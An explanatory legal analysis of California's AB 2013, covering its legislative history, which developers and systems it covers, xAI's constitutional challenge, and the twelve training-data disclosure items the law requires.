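# California's AB 2013 and the disclosure of generative AI training data

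## What California requires and how the law was passed

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is a California law that requires developers of generative artificial intelligence, which produces text, images, audio or video, to publish a summary of the data used to train their systems. A developer must post the summary on its own website before it offers a covered system to Californians, whether free or paid, and again before each substantial modification. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022. The summary must address twelve items, including the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and the first deadline was 1 January 2026. Three days before that deadline, xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, arguing that the law is unconstitutional.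 In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and the law remains in force. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November.

The statute consists of just two sections of the Civil Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy from a database of AI laws. Section 3110 defines six terms, and section 3111 sets out the duty, the twelve items and three exemptions. The Legislature included no findings or statement of purpose, so the best record of what lawmakers wanted is the analyses that legislative staff wrote before the votes.

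### How a generative model is made

A generative model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its makers choose a structure and a body of data, and a training procedure sets the parameters by trial and correction. The model's abilities therefore depend heavily on data that, in most cases, other people wrote, drew or recorded.

Developers first collect training data. They run programs that copy web pages in bulk, license archives from publishers, keep some of what users type into their products, pay people to write examples, and have existing models generate more. They store this material in datasets, which may be a crawl of several billion web pages, a library of captioned photographs, or a few thousand questions with good answers. AB 2013 does not define "dataset". Tene, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in *California's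 AB 2013*, interprets "data" and "datasets" broadly, as covering any item used in training, from raw information to copyrightable works, because the law's list of disclosures mentions data "protected by copyright".

Little of this material is usable in its raw form. Engineers strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicate pages, filter out spam and abuse, and sometimes remove addresses and telephone numbers. They also decide what proportion of the data should be computer code, news, and each language. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, the units a language model processes and generates. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one, and English prose averages roughly four tokens for every three words. Developers usually give the size of a text dataset in tokens, and the largest datasets contain many trillions.

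In pre-training, which uses most of the data, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that does come next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 10 percent gives an error of about 2.3, and 50 percent gives about 0.7. After trillions of these adjustments, the parameters hold a good deal of information about grammar, facts and style, as well as some passages of the original text word for word. Image generators commonly learn by restoring pictures to which the developer has added noise, but their output reflects the training pictures just as closely.

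Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as sample conversations by hired writers or people's ratings of competing answers. It turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Developers hold back other data to check progress during training (validation) and to measure the result (testing). AB 2013 defines training to include all of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was the first committee to examine the bill. Its consultant wrote in *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis for the hearing of 30 April, that testing, validating and fine-tuning are not fundamental to training and suggested dealing with them elsewhere in the bill, but the definition stayed the same.

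The consultant began with an old programmers' saying, "garbage in, garbage out", to explain why the public should care which data a developer picked. A model trained on little Portuguese or little chemistry will be poor at that subject. Models also pick up biases from their data. If most of the photographs labeled "doctor" show men, an image generator will tend to draw doctors as men. Nobody has looked at most of the items in a collection of billions, and the consultant cited the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a commonly used image dataset. The makers of LAION-5B had scraped it from the internet automatically, and some of the images came from large sites such as Reddit and Twitter.

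The choice of data also creates legal risk, since a developer may be sued for copying books or videos without permission and may violate privacy law by gathering personal details. Staff in both houses quoted an April 2024 *New York Times* investigation of how companies weighed those risks. According to the newspaper, people at Meta discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to obtain long texts. They also discussed collecting copyrighted material from the internet even if it led to lawsuits, because negotiating licenses would take too long. Google, like OpenAI, transcribed YouTube videos to obtain text.

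Mistakes in choosing training data are hard to reverse because training spreads each item's influence across the model's parameters, so an engineer can't delete it from any single place. The Assembly consultant wrote that removing an item meant retraining the model from scratch, and cited an estimate of four to seven months for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Approximate methods of making a model forget an item take less computation, but retraining without the item is still the only sure method.

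Developers who run short of human-made material can generate synthetic data, which the consultant discussed at greater length than any other kind. Synthetic data helps where real data is scarce, sensitive or biased, but it may be less varied than real data or add biases of its own. When successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones, errors build up until the results are useless, an effect known as model collapse. The consultant cited an example from *Scientific American* in which the tenth model in such a chain, asked about historical English architecture, produced gibberish about jackrabbits. This is an extreme case because developers normally mix synthetic data with human-made data, but a buyer can't know the proportions unless the developer discloses them.

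In 2024 outsiders knew little about the data used to train generative AI. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to explain how it had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 25 June, quotes an article on the problem by Jack Hardinges and colleagues in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. That article relies on Schaul and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information, copyrighted works and other material taken without consent. If that was right, some developers would have to find out what data they had used before they could comply with a disclosure law. A group of news organizations including the Associated Press and Gannett had asked regulators to require transparency about training sets.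 Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer had introduced a federal bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would set standards for that transparency. The committee's staff knew of no earlier California bill on the subject.

### Purposes, supporters and opponents

Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 2013 on 31 January 2024 without a formal outside sponsor. She wrote that AI had become hard to avoid while public confidence in it lagged, and that many people had reasonable questions about how companies made AI products and whether they were better than what they replaced. She argued that information about training data would let buyers decide whether to trust a system, compare it with competitors, or take measures against its shortcomings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed. Its consultant argued that businesses buying AI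 products and people giving sensitive information in return for a service could not make an informed choice at the time.

The bill took on other purposes as it moved through the legislature. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that transparency helps people find and reduce biases, address hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and expose privacy and copyright problems. Among the advocates, the Concept Art Association, which speaks for artists, called the industry's way of acquiring data "unscrupulous, opaque and predatory". Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, pointed to Clearview AI, a company that had scraped social media for a database of almost 20 billion images. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know whether their personal information had been used in systems that decide who gets hired or how well an employee performs. By 20 August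 2024, ten organizations were listed as supporters, including the Transparency Coalition, Secure Justice, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and three bodies of the Democratic Party.

These aims do not all require the same document. Someone choosing between two chatbots needs a general description of the data each developer used. An illustrator who suspects that a company copied her drawings needs to know about particular works, and a general description will at best tell her where to look. The Legislature never prescribed a format for the disclosures, although Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, had raised a similar problem in the spring. The group wrote that highly technical disclosures might be enough for engineers and scientists, but that if they were meant for reasonably tech-savvy members of the public, the state would probably have to prescribe a format, or the results would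 be useless to almost everyone.

Privacy advocates had hoped for a second law. AB 3204, by the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required organizations that train AI on personal information to register with the California Privacy Protection Agency, pay an annual fee and name the categories of information they used. The Assembly consultant expected that the registry would identify everyone who trained AI on personal information and that AB 2013 would require fuller disclosures from some of them. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held AB 3204 back, and AB 2013 advanced without it.

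The main opposition came from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which took the position "oppose unless amended". Its members included TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and associations of bankers, insurers and land title companies. The coalition complained that the bill was burdensome and unclear, created exposure to liability and failed to protect trade secrets. It also argued that a buyer who knows what a model was trained on still does not know whether it will perform well at a given task. That is a fair point against Irwin's consumer argument, at least where a buyer can try the product, but it does not apply to the bill's copyright and privacy purposes, for which the contents of the data matter whether or not the model works. Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, opposed the bill outright. Among other things, it objected to the words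 "including, but not be limited to" before the list of disclosures, which it said left companies unsure of what the state expected.

The coalition's letter made four specific requests, and the Assembly consultant answered each of them:

- The coalition wanted a tighter definition of training and a bill confined to "high-risk" AI. The consultant was open to redefining training, and did not take up the high-risk limit.
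- It called the definition of "developer" overbroad and vague. The consultant replied that it was broad but not vague, since anyone who produced or substantially modified a system through training would have to describe the datasets they had used.
- It asked for an exemption for systems already in use. The consultant saw no reason to exempt products that Californians were already using, but conceded that developers might have no record of when they had first and last used a given dataset.
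- It asked the Legislature to rule out lawsuits by private parties. The consultant thought such a clause unnecessary.

### Amendments and votes

The Legislature amended AB 2013 four times in seven months. The legislative dates and votes below come from Plural Policy's *AB 2013* (2024), and the lawsuit's filing date from PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

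| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2024 | Irwin introduces the bill | |
| 22 April 2024 | First amendments, in the Assembly | |
| 30 April 2024 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approves it | 8–1 |
| 2 May 2024 | Second amendments, in the Assembly | |
| 20 May 2024 | Assembly passes it | 56–8 |
| 17 June 2024 | Third amendments, in the Senate | |
| 25 June 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 10–1 |
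| 19 August 2024 | Fourth amendments, in the Senate | |
| 26 August 2024 | Senate passes it | 38–0 |
| 27 August 2024 | Assembly accepts the Senate's changes | 75–0 |
| 28 September 2024 | Governor Newsom signs it | |
| 29 December 2025 | xAI sues in federal court | |
| 1 January 2026 | First deadline for summaries | |
| 4 March 2026 | District court refuses a preliminary injunction | |
| 18 November 2026 | Ninth Circuit hears xAI's appeal | |

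The bill Irwin introduced, preserved in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), covered more kinds of AI than the law does but required much less disclosure. It applied to all AI, including systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. For each dataset, a developer would have had to disclose its source or owner, the categories of data in it, the period of collection, the dates of first and last use, and whether the developer had bought it, licensed it or found it in the public domain. Developers would also have had to disclose any use of synthetic data. The bill contained no exemptions and did not require developers to publish anything after the single deadline of 1 January 2026.

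The amendments of 22 April increased the disclosures required for each dataset from five items to eleven. The additions included the number of data points, whether the dataset contained personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent, and a description of any cleaning. A developer that had merged datasets would have to make the disclosures for each of the originals. Developers would have to publish again each time they made a system available. The amendments also added the definition of training that includes testing and fine-tuning, and the first exemption, for systems whose sole purpose is security.

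On 2 May, at the suggestion of the privacy committee's staff, the Assembly replaced "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets". The committee's consultant worried that even if no single detail was proprietary, all of them together could allow a competitor to infer exactly what had gone into a system. The list of items to disclose stayed as long as before, but developers would no longer have to address each dataset separately. This may be the most important edit in the bill's history. The earlier wording would have tied every answer to a particular dataset, so a reader could learn which one held personal information. Under the new wording, a developer can arguably answer the question once for all its datasets. The May amendments also replaced the bill's definition of artificial intelligence with one that the committee had used in other bills.

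The June amendments, made at the start of the Senate's work, mostly eased the bill's requirements. They let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. They removed the rule about merged datasets and the date of last use, which was half of the item that the Assembly consultant had thought hard to supply. They also moved the synthetic-data disclosure into the summary as its twelfth item. The amendments exempted systems that operate aircraft, as well as military and national security systems available only to federal bodies. The definition of "developer" no longer covered those who build systems only for corporate affiliates or for a hospital's medical staff. For systems available before 1 January 2025, developers could rely on information reasonably available to them. If they found none, they could describe how they had searched and state that the information was not available.

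The largest cut came on 19 August, when the Senate confined the bill to generative AI. Staff had explained that Netflix's suggestions come from predictive AI, which learns from a small, specific body of data such as viewing habits, while ChatGPT is generative and learned from the text of the internet. The coalition had complained in June that the existing definition arguably captured simple regression models, which insurers and banks have used for decades. The August amendment met that complaint, but it separated systems by what they produce, whereas the coalition had proposed separating them by risk. The amendment also removed much of what the California Labor Federation had asked for, though the federation stayed on the list of supporters. Programs that score job applicants are usually predictive, and their developers now do not have to provide a summary unless the system is also generative.

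Other August changes loosened some requirements and tightened others. The Senate limited the bill to systems released on or after 1 January 2022 and defined "substantial modification" as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance. A developer would now have to state whether and why it had cleaned or processed the data, but not describe the work. The Senate also deleted the June allowance for older systems, so a developer with poor records for a 2022 model could no longer report that it had searched for the information and failed to find it.

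The requirement to describe the data changed in a way typical of the drafting, as the bill texts collected in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) show. The January version would have required developers to give "a clear definition of each category" of data in a dataset. The April version added the data's format and sample values, which would have made examples of the training data public. The enacted version requires only a description of the types of data points, meaning the types of labels in labeled datasets and the general characteristics of unlabeled ones.

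Opposition shrank as the bill narrowed. Eleven organizations opposed it in late June. By 20 August the Senate listed only three: Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association, the last of which still wanted amendments on scope, clarity and trade secrets. The bankers, the insurers and the Chamber of Commerce were no longer listed. Votes against the bill also fell. Senator Niello cast the only vote against it in the Judiciary Committee but voted for it on the floor two months later. In the Assembly, eight members voted no in May and none did in August. The official history records the Senate vote as 38 to 0, but the Assembly's final floor analysis, also in the CalMatters collection, names 39 senators in favor.

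The Assembly approved the amended bill on 27 August, one day after the Senate, by suspending a rule that would have delayed the vote until the 28th. That evening, Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Data Transparency Bill Passed in California* (2024) described it as the most comprehensive measure of its kind in the country and noted that Newsom had not yet taken a position. He signed it a month later as Chapter 817 of the year's statutes. It was one of 17 AI bills he signed in about thirty days, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* (2024), a law firm's briefing. In the same period he vetoed SB 1047, a more contentious bill on AI safety. After AB 2013 was signed, developers had fifteen months to prepare their first summaries.

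## Which developers and systems are covered, and the reach back to 2022

To decide whether it owed a training data summary on 1 January 2026, a company had to check whether its product was generative AI, whether it was the developer, and whether the product was for members of the public and available to Californians. It then had to check the release date and the exemptions. OpenAI or Google could answer these questions easily, but the answers are harder for old models and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

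### Systems, developers and users

California Civil Code section 3110 defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Generative AI is the kind that produces "derived synthetic content", such as text, images, video or audio, resembling its training data in structure and characteristics. This definition covers chatbots, image generators and voice cloners. The words "such as" leave room for outputs the Legislature didn't list, like computer code. A program that scores loan applications isn't covered, because a score doesn't resemble the application files the program learned from. Translation software is harder to classify because its users want a faithful rendering, not new content. But it produces text much like the text it learned from, so the law's wording probably covers it.

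A developer is a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public. A hobbyist can be a developer, and so can a city that builds a chatbot for its residents.

A substantial modification is any update, such as a new version or release, that "materially changes" what a system does or how well it performs. Retraining and fine-tuning can both count. The law does not say how large a change must be to be material. Replacing the underlying model clearly qualifies, while fixing a broken button does not. Connecting a chatbot to a search engine seems to count because it changes what the chatbot can do, although the developer would have little new data to describe if no training was involved. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether every round of fine-tuning counts or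 only those with a material effect. The second reading is more natural, since otherwise a developer that retrained a model to correct one misspelled name would have to post documentation again.

The bill originally applied to systems built for use by any "third party". As the successive texts collected by CalMatters show, the Senate changed this in August 2024 to "members of the public", a phrase that fits a supplier with a single corporate customer less well. Two groups do not count as members of the public:

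- *Affiliates.* In ordinary usage these are companies under common ownership or control, though AB 2013 borrows its definition from another part of the Civil Code, section 1799.1a. If a bank's technology subsidiary builds a drafting assistant for the rest of the group, it owes no summary.
- *A hospital's medical staff.* An assistant that summarizes patient records for the hospital's doctors falls outside the law, whoever built it. The Assembly's final floor analysis described both exclusions as covering systems developed "exclusively" for these users, so a hospital that opened the same assistant to patients would lose the benefit. The law doesn't define "medical staff", and a nurse may or may not belong to it.

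The law has no similar exclusion for employees in general. A company's staff are not the public in the usual sense, but a lawyer could argue that if the Legislature had to exclude hospital doctors by name, other workers must count as members of the public. That argument probably fails because the system must also be "publicly available to Californians for use", and an internal tool is not. The Legislature added the word "publicly" in June 2024.

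The law covers both free and paid systems. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024), a law firm's guide for developers, treats public availability as the key question and concludes that a system that isn't publicly available appears to fall outside the law, whether or not its maker earns money from it. The developer's location doesn't matter either, so a company in Paris whose app Californians can download has the same duty as one in San Francisco.

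AB 2013 is less clear about how open a release must be. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes a "limited public release" of xAI's first model, Grok-1, in November 2023 and a full release a few months later. A limited release like that probably counts, but a test with fifty invited users might not. Coverage is also uncertain for a larger group of products, those sold only to businesses under negotiated contracts. Ordinary Californians can't buy these products but may use them through a business customer's website. Section 3111 doesn't specify who has to make the system available, so a supplier could owe a summary because its customer made the system available to the public.

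AB 2013 has no minimum threshold for users, revenue or computing power. By contrast, California's AI Transparency Act, a separate law on marking and detecting AI-generated content, applies only to systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users (California Business and Professions Code section 22757.1). AB 2013 also doesn't exempt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A student who fine-tunes such a model and uploads the result for others to use is a developer under the law's wording. She has to post her summary on "the developer's internet website", though she may not have one. She could argue that a file of parameters isn't yet a "system or service" because it does nothing until a person runs it with other software. This argument has some basis in the text, which never uses the word "model", but it would also exempt large companies that publish their parameters,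 and nothing in the bill's history suggests that lawmakers wanted that.

### The three exemptions

A generative system that meets all these conditions may still be exempt. One exemption covers systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", a term from California's consumer privacy act. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) summarizes the term as covering detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and other malicious or illegal acts, helping to prosecute those responsible, and protecting people's physical safety. The privacy act applies parts of this definition only to businesses, and the August 2024 amendments extended it to any developer or user. A program that invents phishing emails to test a company's defenses could qualify, but a general chatbot that security analysts use could not, because security is not its sole purpose.

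The exemption for systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace is narrower still, and does not cover an airline's booking assistant. The Legislature added it when the bill still covered predictive systems, which are more likely than generative ones to help fly a plane. Because the law now covers only generative AI, the exemption applies to few systems.

The last exemption is for systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity. A contractor that sold the same system to a state police force would lose the exemption. A company that supplied the Pentagon with its public chatbot wouldn't qualify either, since Californians can use that too. A system that only a federal agency can use is hardly "publicly available to Californians", so this exemption mostly confirms that the law doesn't cover such systems. xAI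 argues in its First Amendment claim that all three exemptions are viewpoint discrimination.

### The timing sentence

California Civil Code section 3111 sets the whole timetable in a single sentence, which has three working parts:

- "On or before January 1, 2026" sets the first deadline.
- "Before each time thereafter" that a system or a substantial modification "is made publicly available to Californians for use" repeats the duty for later releases. The developer has to post before the launch, not soon after it.
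- "Released on or after January 1, 2022" limits the systems and modifications that count.

The 2022 date refers to when a system was released, so the law also covers training data collected before then. If a developer trained a model on web pages collected from 2016 to 2021 and released it in February 2022, the developer's summary has to cover those pages.

Law firms have paraphrased the date differently. Foley & Lardner and Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) use the statute's word and apply the law to systems *released* since the start of 2022. Pillsbury wrote that the bill would apply to systems *made available* to Californians since then, and Goodwin (2026) used similar words. Both wordings cover most of the same models, but a model released in 2021 and still available in 2022 is covered only by the second. The statute uses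 both expressions in one sentence, which suggests that they have different meanings, and it attaches the 2022 date to "released".

The law's release date applies to modifications as well as whole systems, so a 2020 model that its developer substantially modified in 2023 is covered. Goodwin (2025) and Perkins Coie both read the law this way, but neither addresses what the developer must then describe. Section 3111 requires documentation of the data used to train "the generative artificial intelligence system or service", with no separate rule for modifications. Read literally, this means that one substantial update in 2023 obliges the developer to describe all the data used to train the model, including data from 2020 or earlier. A developer could argue that this defeats the purpose of a cut-off and that only the data used for the update should count. The text better supports the literal reading,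 which is also more useful to people reading the disclosure, since fine-tuning data is usually a tiny part of the whole.

The law's reach is least clear for models that developers withdrew before 2026. In its motion, xAI says the law covers all models released since 2022, "even those no longer regularly used by consumers", and PPC Land later reported this scope as fact. The law firm Alston & Bird was a little more cautious, writing that the obligations "appear to be backwards looking" and would apply to any generative service that had been publicly available in California since the start of 2022. However, xAI's wording describes models that few people still use, not models that are no longer available. xAI also had an interest in reading the law broadly, because a heavier burden strengthened its case against the law.

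The law's word order leaves it unclear which systems the 2026 deadline covers. The phrase about public availability appears only after "thereafter", so readers have to infer the deadline's scope from the rest of the sentence. If only the release date carries over, a developer owed a summary for every model released since the start of 2022, including those it had shut down, but applying the present-tense "is made publicly available" as well would limit the deadline to models that Californians could still use.

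The narrower reading is probably right. It doesn't require splitting the description in half, and it fits the bill's purpose of informing consumers, who can't choose or avoid a product that no longer exists. When the Assembly's privacy committee considered existing systems in April 2024, its consultant defended covering products "already available to Californian consumers", not products that had been withdrawn. The best argument for the broader reading comes from copyright and privacy. A novelist whose book was used to train a 2023 model has much the same grievance after the company switches the model off.

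Later legislation hasn't settled the matter. The official digest of AB 316, a later act on legal defenses in AI cases, describes AB 2013 as applying to a system "released on or after January 1, 2022, and made publicly available", which fits either reading. In 2025 the California Legislature also re-enacted section 3111 in a code-maintenance bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025). Lawmakers corrected the ungrammatical phrase "including, but not be limited to" but did not change the dates or coverage.

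### Old records and the charge of retroactivity

Even a willing developer can find it hard to describe training data years later. Goodwin's 2025 briefing cites models that have changed over time and datasets scraped from the web, some without clear records of origin or license. The firm thinks that checking third-party datasets or pretrained models for licensed material or personal information may be "practically infeasible". Perkins Coie adds that some developers may not have kept the data at all. An engineer who downloaded a collection in 2021, filtered it and deleted the original may be unable to determine how much of it was copyrighted.

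xAI's motion shows what this means for one company. It began developing models in March and April 2023 and followed Grok-1 with Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025. The law's release date therefore takes in every main version of Grok, and xAI had finished the first two before Newsom signed the bill. If the obligations are as sweeping as they appear, the company argues, it would have to locate, catalog and summarize information about all its datasets, at a cost that rises with the age of the model. That is plausible as a general matter, though xAI is a young company, and a developer with models from early 2022 would have a harder job.

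Developers can summarize their training data at a high level and give sizes in general ranges, which makes compliance somewhat easier. But lawmakers dropped the June 2024 allowance for older systems, so the text doesn't clearly permit any answer from a developer that has searched its records and found nothing.

AB 2013's duty to post began in 2026 and applies to what a developer publishes from then on, so the law doesn't make a developer's silence in 2023 unlawful. It is therefore not retroactive in the strict sense, which means changing the legal consequences of things people have already done. Goodwin nonetheless calls 1 January 2022 the law's "retroactive cutoff", and xAI's lawyers also use the word "retroactively". The Software & Information Industry Association complained that the bill was retroactive before it passed.

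The critics use "retroactive" more loosely, and they have a point. The content of the summary depends on decisions developers made before the duty to disclose existed, when they had no legal reason under AB 2013 to keep records and may have expected to keep the details private. xAI bases part of its takings claim on those expectations. The strength of the complaint depends on which reading of the timing sentence is correct. If the first deadline applied only to models still on offer, developers could avoid it by withdrawing old models, and those who kept selling them had fifteen months' notice. If it also applied to withdrawn models, nothing a developer did after September 2024 could have released it from the duty, which is much closer to retroactivity in the strict sense.

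### Four invented cases

A company that released a story-writing program in June 2021 and still offers it owes no summary, because it released the program before 2022 and has never modified it. Only a paraphrase like Pillsbury's supports the opposite conclusion, and the statute's word "released" should prevail over it. The answer is less certain if the company put the unchanged model into a new phone app in 2024. The app might be a new "service" with its own release date, and the law doesn't define "service" or "release".

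A second company launched an image generator in March 2023 and shut it down in October 2024. On the narrower reading of the timing sentence, it doesn't have to post a summary, though a cautious company with good records might post one anyway. If the company made its current generator by training the old one further, the current product's summary should include the old training images. If it published the 2023 model's parameters, it can't really withdraw the model, because other people's copies remain available to Californians. In that case the company probably still has to post a summary, because section 3111 doesn't require the developer itself to offer the system.

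The third case is a start-up with six employees that downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on 40,000 questions and answers about tenancy law, and offers the result free to renters in California. The start-up is a developer under the enacted text because it has substantially modified a generative system for the public. Foley & Lardner, Goodwin and Perkins Coie all warn that fine-tuning or retraining another company's model can bring a business under the law.

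The Assembly's final floor analysis, given to members just before the final vote, said that the Senate had limited disclosure to the original developers, "even if a third party further trains the system through fine-tuning". This contradicts the statute, which defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a system and mentions fine-tuning in its definition of modification. California courts start with the words of a statute and usually turn to its history when the words are unclear, and here they are fairly clear. The analyst may have been describing a different change. In June the Senate had added "by the developer", so that the duty covers data "used by the developer to train" the system. This spares the original developer from describing data that third parties add later, which is a smaller concession than the one the analysis reported.

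The start-up has to post a summary before it launches, but the law can be read two ways on whether that summary must describe the billions of web pages behind the model it downloaded. The words "used by the developer" suggest that the start-up need only describe its own 40,000 examples and any questions it used for testing. But the summary must cover the datasets used "in the development of" the system, and the downloaded model is part of that development. The first reading is better, because the law makes the summary one part of the documentation about the developer's own data. It also matches the April 2024 committee analysis, in which companies were expected to describe the datasets "they used". The start-up would do well to link to the original developer's summary, if there is one, although the law doesn't require it.

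Finally, a furniture retailer might rent access to a large company's model to run a chatbot on its website. The retailer writes the chatbot's instructions and lets it look up products and the returns policy, but trains nothing. In everyday language, the retailer does "design" or "produce" an AI service for the public. Goodwin thinks the law could extend to "a vast array of businesses" that deploy leading models, although the firm bases this on retraining and fine-tuning. Perkins Coie likewise warns companies that integrate their own products with existing systems. But the retailer has almost no training data to describe. Because the law counts testing as training, a strictly literal reading might require it to summarize the few hundred sample questions that staff typed in before the launch. It's hard to believe that the Legislature wanted this, and the more sensible result is that only the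 model's maker has to provide a summary.

xAI asked a court whether it would have to make disclosures for systems that it licensed, or that others had developed and it had incorporated and optimized. Judge Jesus Bernal declined to answer in a March 2026 order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. Until a court answers, a shopper who wants to know what the furniture chatbot was trained on depends on the retailer to name the model behind it, which AB 2013 doesn't clearly require. If the retailer later pays to have the model fine-tuned on past customer chats, it will have to publish a summary, as the start-up does, and disclose whether those chats contain personal information.

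## The twelve items a summary must contain

Section 3111(a) of the California Civil Code lists twelve items that a developer's summary must cover. Six begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them largely with a yes or no. The other six call for a name, number, date or short description. Popular AI points out that none of the twelve expressly requires a searchable list of individual works.

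### Where the data came from

Developers must give "the sources or owners of the datasets". The "or" lets them choose which to name, and web data gives them many options because many parties have usually handled it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. According to the paper, a photographer usually owns the copyright in a picture, and someone else may upload it to a website that a third party runs. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies the site into an archive of the web. CommonPool's makers extracted image addresses and captions from that archive, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, distributes the resulting table.

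A developer that trained on CommonPool could call any of these a source. It should probably name CommonPool's makers or Hugging Face, because the item concerns the source of the dataset, not of each picture in it. That answer would help an engineer, who could download the same table and search it, but most photographers have never heard of CommonPool. Naming owners will seldom be easier, since a web crawl contains pages belonging to millions of people.

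Developers must also state whether they purchased or licensed the datasets. They don't have to give the price, the seller or the terms, and a developer that copied everything from the open web can answer no. A yes is harder to interpret because "licensed" could mean a negotiated contract with a photo agency or a clause in a chatbot's terms of service that permits training on what users type.

"Licensed" could also refer to a free public license. CommonPool has a Creative Commons license that allows commercial use, but Hong and colleagues note that it covers only the table of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the web. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had licensed the dataset even if no photographer had given it permission to use their images.

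### Purpose, size and type

Developers must describe how the datasets "further the intended purpose" of the system, which is probably the easiest item on the list. For a chatbot, it would be enough to say in a sentence that the model learns to write and picks up facts from web pages. The developer doesn't have to explain why it chose one dataset over another or how heavily it relied on each.

Developers must give the number of data points, but they may use "general ranges" and, for "dynamic datasets", estimates. The law doesn't define "dynamic", which presumably describes collections that keep changing, such as a store of user conversations. It also doesn't limit the width of a range, so a developer could give one as wide as one billion to one trillion.

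A bigger difficulty is that the law doesn't define "data point". A 900-word web page could count as one data point, as 900 if each word counts, or as about 1,200 if each token does. CommonPool has 12.8 billion data points if each image and its caption count as one, and 25.6 billion if they count separately. Two developers with identical data could publish figures that differ by a factor of a thousand and both be right. A developer ought to state the unit it used, since the number means little without it, but the law doesn't expressly require this.

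The item on types of data points defines that term differently for labeled and unlabeled datasets. For datasets without labels, developers must describe the "general characteristics" of the data, and "English-language text from public web pages" would be a fair answer. For datasets with labels, "types of data points" means "the types of labels used". A label is a tag that identifies what an example is, such as a diagnosis attached to an X-ray. Read literally, this item would require a developer that trained on labeled chest X-rays to disclose that the labels were diagnoses, but not that the images were X-rays. The Legislature probably assumed that the labels would reveal the contents, as they often do.

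None of these items requires a developer to give proportions. A Brazilian teacher comparing two chatbots would want to know how much of each one's training data was in Portuguese, but a developer can mention "text in many languages" without giving the share in each language.

### Copyright, trademark and patent

Developers must disclose whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects "any data" in their datasets, or whether all of it is in the public domain. Any dataset collected from the web on a large scale almost certainly includes protected data.

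In the United States, copyright begins automatically when someone writes down or records an original work. The author doesn't have to register it or add a copyright notice, and the work needs only a little creativity. Protection generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, or 95 years from publication for most older works and works made for an employer. As of 2026, works published in the United States before 1931 are in the public domain. The web is much younger, so copyright still protects nearly everything people have written for it.

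Exceptions include federal agencies' own publications, which are in the public domain, and works by authors who have given up their rights. As Goodwin observes, copyright protects creative expression and not individual facts, so it doesn't cover a list of daily temperatures. Open licenses often cause confusion. Wikipedia's articles are free to reuse on certain conditions, but their authors still hold the copyright, so a dataset made only of Wikipedia articles would still require a yes.

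Because of the word "any", a developer would have to answer yes even if 99.9999 percent of a crawl of one billion pages were in the public domain, since a thousand protected pages would remain. In a real crawl, only a small minority of pages are in the public domain.

A reader therefore learns little from a bare yes that she couldn't have guessed. She doesn't find out which works the developer used, what share of the data they made up, or whether the developer had permission. Nor does a yes mean that the developer broke the law, since it may have had a license or a good fair use defense. An answer that everything is in the public domain is much more informative, because few developers could give it apart from those that had trained only on old material, such as nineteenth-century books.

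An earlier version of this item covered protected data "requiring the purchase or licensure of the data", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the analysis for the hearing of 30 April 2024. Under that wording, a developer that answered yes would have come close to admitting that it needed permission, which is the main point in dispute in many AI copyright lawsuits. The enacted item has no such condition, so developers can answer it without taking a position on fair use, but authors learn less from the answer.

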